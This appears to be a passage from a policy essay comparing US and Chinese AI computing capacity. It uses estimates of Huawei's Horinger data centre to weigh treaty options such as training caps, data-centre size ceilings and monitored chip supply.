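Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that it has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They worked this out mostly from satellite images, using the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much power the chips could draw. Blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapour suggested that buildings were in use.

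A country can use this method to learn a lot about another's data centres without permission, but the result is imprecise. The true figure for Horinger could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 by early 2028.

The difference would matter greatly if an agreement collapsed. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, Colossus 2 could complete such a run in about three weeks, while Horinger would need more than nine months. China would therefore have much less time to respond to cheating than the United States would, and a freeze at current levels would make that disadvantage permanent.

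One site is an imperfect guide to a whole country, and TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reports that part of a much larger Chinese site is already operating. But national figures also show a wide gap. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

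Chinese leaders may nonetheless expect to be in a stronger position in two years, which would give them a reason to delay a freeze. China is rapidly adding electricity supply, and Yew and Wen say this could help it narrow the AI gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026). Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, although Nvidia's chips will get more computing out of each unit of memory.

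A common ceiling on the size of data centres would be more attractive to China than a freeze. If neither country could build one larger than Colossus 2, American companies would have to stop enlarging their biggest sites, while Chinese companies could keep expanding theirs for years. The United States would give up part of its lead, so it would need to believe that the danger outweighed the loss. It would also want strict limits on training, to stop China from using the extra capacity to build stronger models.

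The United States could instead offer chips, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The think tank uses this figure to argue against selling the chips, but the figure also shows how much Washington has to bargain with. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how foreign buyers use their chips, the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries.

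The United States could supply chips to monitored Chinese data centres with slow outside connections, where companies could run existing models but not train large new ones. China would get some of the economic benefits of AI without gaining the means to overtake the United States. China could expel the inspectors and keep the chips, but small deliveries, each following a successful round of inspections, would limit the American loss. They would also avoid the fault in the Baruch Plan, because neither country would have to make its whole concession first. Chinese officials would also have reason for caution, since Washington could stop the deliveries at any time, and a new president might do so.
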